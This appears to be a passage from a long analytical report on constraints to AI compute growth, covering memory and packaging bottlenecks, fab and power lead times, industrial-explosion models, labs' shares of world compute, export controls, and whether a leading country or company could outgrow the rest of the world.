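High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. They stack thin memory dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, so one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. HBM also takes roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits.

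Memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but that leaves less memory for computers and phones. TSMC reported in 2026 that rising memory prices were hurting sales of cheaper phones and PCs. A new memory fab, like a logic fab, takes years to build. HBM has also begun to compete for TSMC's scarce capacity, because some stacks sit on a control chip that TSMC makes on its 3 nm process.

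### Which step limits supply now

The evidence is strongest for packaging as the bottleneck. In July Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival method, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reasoning holds only if a lack of packaging is keeping some customers from buying more wafers.

The shortage of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers is nearly as severe. Epoch AI found logic dies plentiful compared with memory and packaging in 2025, but TSMC has since decided to build more 3 nm fabs, which it did not normally do once a process had reached its planned capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were in short supply.

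Memory may limit some AI chips as much as packaging does, but its scarcity is harder to compare with that of TSMC's chips. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, against TSMC's 68%. A margin as high as 86% usually means that buyers are competing for too little supply. But TSMC avoids sudden price rises, so its lower margin does not show that its chips are easier to get.

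The packaging shortage will probably ease first, because packaging tools are simpler and customers have other suppliers. Leading-edge wafers and memory both depend on new fabs, most of which will not add much capacity before 2028. Expanding only one of packaging, wafers or memory would mainly move the shortage to another.

### China's position

China can build fabs quickly but cannot buy the best tools for them. VerWey counted 95 new fabs in China between 2010 and 2020, more than four times as many as in the United States. The Chinese fabs took an average of 675 days to build. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the advanced ones.

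The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV lithography machines to China since 2019. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Chinese manufacturers can still make fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines by printing a fine layer in several passes instead of one. The extra steps lengthen production, occupy more tools and create more chances for defects, so a fab of the same size produces fewer good chips.

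Construction time therefore limits China less than equipment, yield and memory do. A Chinese company could finish a new fab in under two years and still be unable to make chips like Nvidia's in it. Chinese firms are developing their own EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, but they would have to mass-produce both reliably before a new fab could compete with TSMC's.

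## Do long lead times cap the growth of compute or only delay it?

A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output, a new US gas plant takes at least four years to develop, and a large grid connection can take seven. Yet the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100.

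Growth in the compute stock has slowed as well. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. In November, its *Data Insights* put the factor at 2.6. Even the slower rate is very fast for an industry whose factories take years to build.

### Ordering ahead

Long waits don't slow growth if buyers order early enough. Suppose a buyer wants deliveries to grow g-fold each year from a supplier with a lead time of L years. The orders it places today will arrive L years from now, so it needs:

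yearly orders today = g^L × yearly deliveries today

If deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year and the lead time is three years, today's orders must be 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6, times today's deliveries. Deliveries still grow 2.5-fold every year, as they would with no lead time, so the delay is visible only in the order book.

Physical plant doesn't have to grow as fast as compute, because chips keep improving. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, by Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted prices, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year while its data-center power has grown threefold, so each watt has done about a third more computing each year. At that rate of improvement, compute can grow 2.5-fold if power grows about 1.9-fold. The table applies the formula to both growth rates,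 and to the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which has been growing about 70% a year.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Orders needed, 1-year lead time | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 1.7× | 1.7× | 4.9× | 14× |
| Power for AI | 1.9× | 1.9× | 6.9× | 25× |
| Compute | 2.5× | 2.5× | 15.6× | 98× |

Orders this large are risky. A buyer who plans for growth of 2.5-fold a year over three years and gets 1.7-fold a year will end up with about three times as much equipment as it needs.

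Suppliers must also be willing to expand. GE Vernova's planned expansion would raise its turbine output by only about 11% a year until 2030. If buyers ordered 25 times its present output, the queue would grow but they would get few extra turbines. TSMC's planned increase in 3 nm wafers is 1.4-fold a year. AI developers have expanded their compute faster than these suppliers have expanded output by using better chips, finding substitutes such as gas engines, and buying a larger share of what the suppliers make.

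Lead times are a much stricter limit when demand rises unexpectedly. Suppose a software advance in early 2027 made every AI chip far more valuable. New spending on fabs takes about two years to add much supply, so money committed after the advance would add little before about 2029. Until then, the world's compute would grow roughly as fast as earlier orders allowed, and a developer that wanted more would have to outbid others for it.

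### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest limits. The analysis covered what industry could supply if developers paid for it, not whether they would.

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would make investors slower to pay. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But nobody knows what so much compute will earn. Epoch AI therefore expected investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, release products, look at the revenue and only then decide on the next step. Each larger step needs a slower kind of construction:

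| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

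Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

Most of that five-year slip comes from investors' caution. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 factors of ten, which adds only 1.8 years to the lead time. The slip is longer because delays accumulate from one step to the next. A developer that takes two years over each tenfold step grows 3.2-fold a year, while one that takes four years grows only 1.8-fold. If investors ordered the next step before seeing results from the last one, much of the slowdown would disappear.

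Epoch AI acknowledges several weak points in its argument. Better benchmarks might reveal a model's value without a long wait for revenue. Builders can sometimes go much faster, as xAI did at Colossus 1, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI's headline estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it suggests near the end of the article that the true figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months".

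So far the leading developers have grown faster than the trend the forecast started from. OpenAI's data-center capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling. If OpenAI's $15 billion of compute tripled every year from mid-2025, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, earlier than in even the forecast without delays.

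This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because both companies have been taking a larger share of the world's compute, which requires less new construction than expanding the total. Growth in the world's total compute is a better test, and it slowed after 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI has also pointed out that leading developers cannot outgrow the industry forever. If their growth had to match the world's, sustaining fourfold growth a year would mean more than doubling AI capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI expects its own growth to slow a little. It forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 12 GW at the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

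A slowdown in chip supply would reduce the growth of the stock of compute only gradually. If additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the latest year's additions make up 60% of the stock. If chip sales then stopped growing, the stock would still grow by 60% the next year, 38% the year after and 27% the year after that, ignoring retired chips.

### The slowest link

Chips need memory and electricity to run, so the scarcest input limits how much compute can start up each year. Suppose packaging plants can supply 10 million H100e this year and their output triples annually, while data centers have power for 20 million more H100e this year and that figure grows by half annually. Packaging is the limit this year, and next year both can support 30 million. The year after, packaging could support 90 million but power only 45 million, so growth in new compute falls from threefold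 to 1.5-fold even though packaging output is still tripling.

Shortages attract investment, and those that suppliers can fix quickly tend to end first. Over time, the limit on compute growth should therefore move from inputs such as packaging toward those with the longest lead times, such as fabs and large power plants.

AI also started as a small customer of very large industries. It draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI, while China alone has over 3,000 GW of power plants. A small customer can double its purchases every year by outbidding others, but once it buys most of an industry's output, its purchases can grow only as fast as the industry does. AI is much closer to that point in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than in electricity.

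Weak demand does not yet seem to be limiting spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output was apparently growing much faster than supply. The big cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

### How far money and governments can shorten the waits

The best evidence on how much urgency can speed up production comes from wars. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compared the growth of production before and after sudden jumps in demand.

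| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× |

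In the cases judged most comparable to robots, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to compute, that would raise 2.5-fold growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. This is probably too optimistic, because the AI industry has already had its demand shock. The sixfold growth of 2023 looks like the immediate response to it, and suppliers have managed 2.5-fold growth since, with buyers offering a great deal of money.

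The wartime cases also relied on converting existing factories. American car plants switched to military vehicles, much as TSMC now converts 5 nm lines to 3 nm. But the synthetic rubber industry barely existed, and it took four years to build even with massive government funding.

Governments can greatly speed up ordinary construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western governments could presumably close part of this gap by simplifying permits and paying for round-the-clock work. China's speed would be harder to copy in chipmaking, which depends on tools from very few suppliers.

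### What AI labor could speed up

A lead time usually consists of office work, time in a supplier's queue, and physical work. AI could help soonest with office work, such as grid studies, engineering drawings and permit applications. It could also shorten queues by helping factories produce more, but it would need robots to replace crews on a building site.

A power plant might have a five-year lead time, with two years for studies and permits, two years in a turbine maker's queue and one year of construction. If AI cut the studies and permits to a few weeks and better-run factories halved the queue, about two years would be left. A buyer that wanted power to grow 1.9-fold a year would then need to order 3.6 times today's deliveries instead of 25 times. It could react faster to surprises and would lose less from a bad forecast. This assumes that regulators and neighbors accept faster decisions,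 though public hearings would still take as long as the law requires.

Robot production also has long lead times. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, and the supply of precision gears for the joints would probably limit output. These estimates assume that people run the expansion and don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

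### An industrial explosion

If AI and robots could do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, an economy could use its output to build more factories and robots without waiting for more workers. Writers on AI call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes no new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that such an AI could control robots, since remote-controlled machines already do skilled physical work. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in about six weeks. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories, but an automated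 economy could reinvest nearly everything it produced.

Binder estimates the maximum growth rate of an economy from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The estimate assumes that the economy produces the mix of goods that best supports its own expansion. With current production methods, output would double about once a year.

Construction delays reduce this rate. A version of the calculation with only one product makes the reason clear. Suppose each unit of plant can produce *a* units of new plant a year, and new plant takes L years to become useful. The growth rate *r* then satisfies:

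r = a × e^(−rL)

Today's plant was built from the output of L years ago, when the economy was e^(−rL) times its present size. If *a* is 0.79, Binder's growth rate with plants running day and night and no delay, the economy doubles in 11 months with no delay, 14 months with a delay of half a year, 22 months with two years, and 35 months with five. In this model the growth rate r stays positive however long the delay, so delay slows growth but never stops it.

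In Binder's detailed version, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output doubles about every 18 months if the delay is two years for buildings and six months for equipment. The two-year figure is an average delay across all the materials in a building. Because builders use materials gradually, it corresponds to a construction time of about four years.

These rates describe an economy that has already shifted toward heavy industry. Getting there from today's economy would take several years, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to build more. In the second part of the series, machinery and metals double within months, while construction grows more slowly and utilities grow slowest. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

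Compute is already doubling faster than Binder's automated economy would, so an industrial explosion might add little to the growth of compute at first. Its main effect would come later, once AI had used up the spare capacity of the industries it depends on and could grow only as fast as they did.

Growth could also be faster than Binder's basic estimate. The third part allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production methods, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Forethought thinks the number of robots might double in months, and points out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. But nobody knows how to make a chip factory that copies itself the way living things do.

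### Objections to the explosion

Economists disagree about whether explosive growth is possible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against it and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because the effect of physical bottlenecks remained an open question.

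A model by the economists Jones and Tonetti gives a reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Every task in it is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. For example, if two tasks have outputs x and y, total production might be 2xy/(x + y). When both outputs are 1, production is 1. If automation makes x practically infinite, production rises only to 2, because y is still 1.

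Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer when the missing input is human labor, but it does not help when the input is a machine that takes years to make, such as an EUV lithography tool.

Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem, and one thought leading-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip sector. By the formula for ordering ahead, an economy that doubles every year and needs five years to add chip capacity would have to start 32 times as much capacity each year as it completes. That may be affordable for a small sector, but ASML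 and its suppliers would have to expand first. Binder had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that a larger sector of the model could hide a bottleneck.

### Steps that must follow one another

Some steps in expanding chip production cannot start until others finish. When ASML announced its EUV expansion in July 2026, the extra machines were one and a half to two and a half years away. Equipping and qualifying a fab then takes at least 18 months, and making the first finished chips takes another five to seven months. Even if the fab building is ready in advance, the sequence takes about three and a half to four and a half years. Companies can spend more to run several sequences at once, but each still takes that long.

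*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how a minimum time for each round of a feedback loop affects self-reinforcing growth. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. In AI research, this ranges from seconds, when an AI edits the software around it, to months for a better training method and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date.

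If the first doubling of capacity takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point capacity would be infinite. If no doubling can take less than six months, the first three still take three and a half years, but every later one takes six months. Capacity then grows fourfold a year, and the growth rate stops rising. Ord expects a similar pattern for AI research, with acceleration followed by steady exponential growth and eventually a plateau.

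The minimum time each round of expansion takes does not determine how much capacity it can add. If every round takes four years, capacity grows 1.8-fold a year when each round multiplies it by ten, and 3.2-fold a year when each multiplies it by a hundred. Very large rounds need builders and suppliers that are already large, so in practice the size of each round depends on the industrial base left by the last one.

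A rival that starts two years late faces the same minimum time for each round of expansion, so if it expands by the same factor each round, it stays two years behind. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

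## Can one competitor pull ahead when all wait for the same suppliers?

Rivals that wait equally long for new chips can still receive very different numbers of them. A competitor's share of compute depends on how much of the industry's output it can buy, as well as on how fast that output grows. At the end of 2025 no AI developer was using much more than 15% of the world's compute, so a leader's share could still grow a lot.

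### Who uses the world's compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, systems that choose posts and adverts on social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

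In September Epoch AI published revised figures for each of the five. The last two columns of the table show them as shares of the world's running compute, using both estimates of the total, 16 million and 12 million H100e.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
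| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company disclosed its data-center power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into a chip count by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then dividing the power by what each type draws, including its share of the surrounding equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). 1.9 GW would therefore power about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were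 an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell.

The researchers checked this against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that by rental prices gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 based on spending, or 4.5-fold based on power. The world's stock roughly tripled that year, so OpenAI's gain in share is much less certain than the amount of compute it had at the end of 2025.

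The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller figure, although cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Google and Meta don't publish how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about 25%.

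### How far a share can rise

If a group of firms has a share *s* of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor *f* each year while the world's grows by a factor *w*, then:

share after n years = s × (f ÷ w)^n

In an illustration Epoch AI gave in May, two firms start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in November, the two firms would hold all of it in under four years.

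Once the firms used nearly all of the world's compute, they could expand only as fast as the industry added more. Their growth would probably slow before then, because the remaining users would be those who value their chips most.

The same arithmetic shows how much a share can change in one year. If a firm buys a fraction *b* of all new chips, its new share is:

(s + b × (w − 1)) ÷ w

Suppose the firm starts the year with 10% of the world's compute, and the total triples during the year from 100 units to 300. If the firm buys half of the 200 new units, it ends with 110, or about 37% of the total. If it buys all of them, it ends with 210, or 70%.

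| Fraction of new chips the firm buys | Share if the world's stock triples | Share if the world's stock grows by half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 37% | 23% |
| 100% | 70% | 40% |

All the firms in this example wait equally long for their chips, yet one could end the year with anything from 3% to 70% of the world's compute. Construction delays still affect how fast shares can change. If they slow the growth of the world's compute, each year's new chips are a smaller part of the total, so a leader needs longer to gain a dominant share, even if it buys every new chip.

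### What the leading labs are buying

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in an August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that Anthropic and OpenAI would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026. Based on contracts already signed, he expected them to take 40% to 50% in 2027. He thought they would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

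This forecast is demanding. Suppose the two companies together start with 18% of the world's compute, and the world total grows 2.6-fold a year. Buying 30% of the new compute in 2026 and 45% in 2027 would raise their share to 25% and then 37%. To reach half by the end of 2028, they would need about 58% of the compute added that year. The 30% share in 2026 is also uncertain. Patel expected each company to end 2026 with more than 5 GW, and about 30 GW of new compute worldwide. If each reaches exactly 5 GW, they will together have taken about 22% of the new power, and if each reaches 6 GW, about 29%.

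The two companies can bid high because they earn more from each chip than most rivals do. Patel put the price of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year and said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. But almost anyone can make money at current prices by running free models and selling access to them. Patel thought the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the world's new compute, enough to make most other uses unprofitable. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell them that much compute. Prices are already rising: Epoch AI reported in May that renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than earlier in the year.

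No AI company could currently afford to rent all the new compute. Patel expected about 50 GW to be added in 2027, which would cost $500 billion to $750 billion a year to rent even at present prices. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. But that was 3.5 times the rate at the start of the year, so this limit is loosening quickly. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which produces better AI.

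Anything that reduced the labs' revenue would weaken the loop. Patel's example was regulation or safety concerns that kept the labs from releasing their best models. Their revenue per megawatt would then stall while competitors' models caught up, and they could no longer easily outbid everyone else.

### Why a sudden bid gains little

If a firm suddenly got a lot of money, other buyers would already have claimed most of the next year or two of chips. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of roughly 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and said that supply limited this growth and that customers wanted more (SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026)). Nvidia has since raised the forecast, but CIO Dive reported that the company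 expected the memory shortage to last until the end of that year.

Nvidia has to reserve supplies early too. Jon Peddie, who follows the graphics chip industry, put its commitments for supply and capacity at $279 billion in August. In November Shilov reported commitments of $390 billion, presumably for the same items. Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold in the quarter to October. The $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at that rate, or about two if its costs grew 70% a year. A new chip designer that wanted the same memory and packaging would have to take what was left or wait.

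Existing chip contracts slow a newcomer. Suppose a firm has 10% of the world's compute and 10% of those contracts, and the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Buyers have contracted for 90% of next year's chips, 60% of the following year's and 20% of the third year's, and the firm can outbid anyone for the rest.

| Year | New chips the firm gets | Its share at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
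| 1 | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | 46% | 34% |
| 3 | 82% | 64% |

Without advance contracts, the firm could have bought every new chip in the first year and ended the year with 65%. Contracts therefore delay its rise by about two years, during which rivals would notice the bidding and could sign contracts of their own. The firm could shorten the delay by paying other companies to give up capacity they already hold, which the next section covers.

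A buyer that prepays or reserves a factory slot two years ahead can therefore get compute that a richer latecomer cannot. An early place in the queue can be worth far more than its price, as with gas turbines. Patel joked that anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them a $400 million EUV machine should wait and resell it for over a billion dollars.

In principle, such high profits should lead suppliers to expand, but companies at the far end of the supply chain take a long time to see the need. Patel said Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough for 100 machines a year by 2030. He thought demand justified more, but doubted that anyone would pay Zeiss to expand faster in the next few years.

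Suppliers also have some influence over who pulls ahead. Peddie reports that Nvidia agreed to provide credit support for AI cloud infrastructure, including up to $105 billion connected with an OpenAI campus in Ohio. This helps OpenAI get a site that lenders might otherwise consider too risky. But a chip designer that sold nearly everything to one or two customers would have little bargaining power, so Nvidia has a reason to keep many buyers in business. In the quarter to July, $49 billion of its $89 billion in data-center revenue came from the largest cloud companies and $40 billion from other customers.

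The large cloud companies have even more influence. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from some of these companies and compete with them. A cloud company that thought a tenant was about to win the whole market might prefer to keep its new chips for itself.

### Export controls

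Governments can limit which competitors get chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese company could not legally get them even by offering twice the market price. Nvidia's outlook in August assumed no revenue from selling AI processors for data centers in China.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The figure excludes compute they rent from foreign companies. Patel put China's share of new compute at under 10%. Even at 10%, a year of 2.6-fold growth in the world's stock would raise China's share of the total only from 5% to about 8%.

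Export controls make the delays unequal, because American companies queue for TSMC's output while Chinese companies wait for Chinese manufacturers to catch up.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

A larger share of compute might eventually lead to a larger share of the world's economic output. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that led in AI could come to produce nearly all of that output without attacking anyone.

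When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But in an industrial explosion the growth rate itself may rise. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, so they grow at 2% and 1% a year at first. After 40 years, their sizes are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and 2. The larger country has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to about 50 times. The formula gives infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, but the leader needs only a period of very fast growth to pull far ahead.

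Davidson also puts this in terms of time. An economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead of it at 3% growth. If both follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times larger than its rival.

Countries that trade grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be about 70% of the total. The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

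No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. If the United States had to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips, its output would fall sharply. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce most of the world's output and could recover quickly if growth were fast, so it might accept the loss or threaten a break to get favorable trade terms.

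Davidson had the most trouble answering the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to make discoveries, while others can buy its products, take them apart and train their own models on the outputs of its AI. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. A robot factory in Germany that ran on American AI would still be part of Germany's economy. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, coordinated effort. He thought the most likely way was for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips.

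He thought a single company was much less likely to succeed, though he still found it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a near-monopoly on advanced AI, perhaps by using better software and the investment it attracted to buy most of the world's compute. It would then need more physical capital than everyone else. Starting with $1 trillion against the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital about nine times before others caught up in AI.

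### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that a modest lead might be enough for a decisive advantage, thought Davidson overestimated how easily rivals could copy the leader. He argued that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer at human speed. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times faster, a foreign engineer would still need months to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because fewer humans would know the secrets.

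Kokotajlo thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start in a software intelligence explosion and avoided being attacked or embargoed. He was confident that a lead of years would be enough and thought that months might be. A company might also do this by selling popular products and using the money to buy the materials and labor for a new industrial base.

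Davidson answered that followers would have advanced AI too, either their own or rented from the leader, so copying would also speed up. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone else will have comparable AI while the leader is building. Davidson expects the software explosion to run out of improvements and others to then catch up, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expects the software explosion and industrial growth to overlap, and thinks the leader's industry will be too large to catch by the time others have comparable AI.

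They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson argued that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent competitor could hack ASML, buy it or outbid it for its own suppliers' parts. Davidson replied that much of ASML's knowledge was in people's heads or on offline machines, and that its factories had taken many years of its suppliers' output to build.

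### How the lead times bear on both arguments

The effect of a head start depends on how many times an economy can double before its rivals start. Suppose everyone follows the same growth path and the leader starts earlier by a period T. If it begins with a share *s* of world output, it will overtake everyone else combined when:

T ÷ doubling time > log₂((1 − s) ÷ s)

The right-hand side is the number of doublings it needs. The table gives the longest doubling time that would suffice, ignoring trade and copying.

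| Starting position | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time with a 6-month lead | With a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of world output | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| 5% of world output | 4.2 | 1.4 months | 5.6 months |
| $1 trillion of capital against $400 trillion | 8.6 | 0.7 months | 2.8 months |

Binder's estimates of an automated economy's doubling time range from four to 18 months. A country as large as the United States might therefore outgrow the world with a two-year lead, but a six-month lead would be slightly too short even at Binder's fastest rate. A small country with a six-month lead would need its economy to double in about six weeks. This would probably require a new kind of manufacturing, such as the microscopic machines that Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI might design. He put the chance that AI could design them within three months between 5% and 50%.

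Compute is an even harder problem for a small leader. A chip takes about five to seven months to make when the factories have room, so a developer with a six-month lead that ordered chips on the first day would receive them about when its lead ran out. Until then, it could grow only by improving its software or getting chips that others had ordered. Kokotajlo considered a case in which Israel led by six months with 5% of the world's compute while the United States had more than ten times as much. He then withdrew the example because he thought that much compute would let the United States catch up quickly.

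Lead times also weaken parts of Davidson's argument. The threefold fall in output he describes may be too small for chips, because a country cut off from ASML could not make new leading-edge fabs until it developed its own EUV machines. Controlling most of the world's output would not help a country much if an essential supplier were in the remainder. And if factories take years to build, followers have years to copy the leader's technology before the leader's economy has doubled many times.

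But slow construction strengthens the route Davidson thought most likely. The United States and its allies already control the main chip factories and toolmakers, and a country they cut off would need years to replace them. A bloc that controlled chip supply could keep its advantage until its rivals had built their own industry, whereas a six-month lead in software could disappear before the leader had built anything.

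## Can a competitor rent, buy or requisition capacity that already exists?

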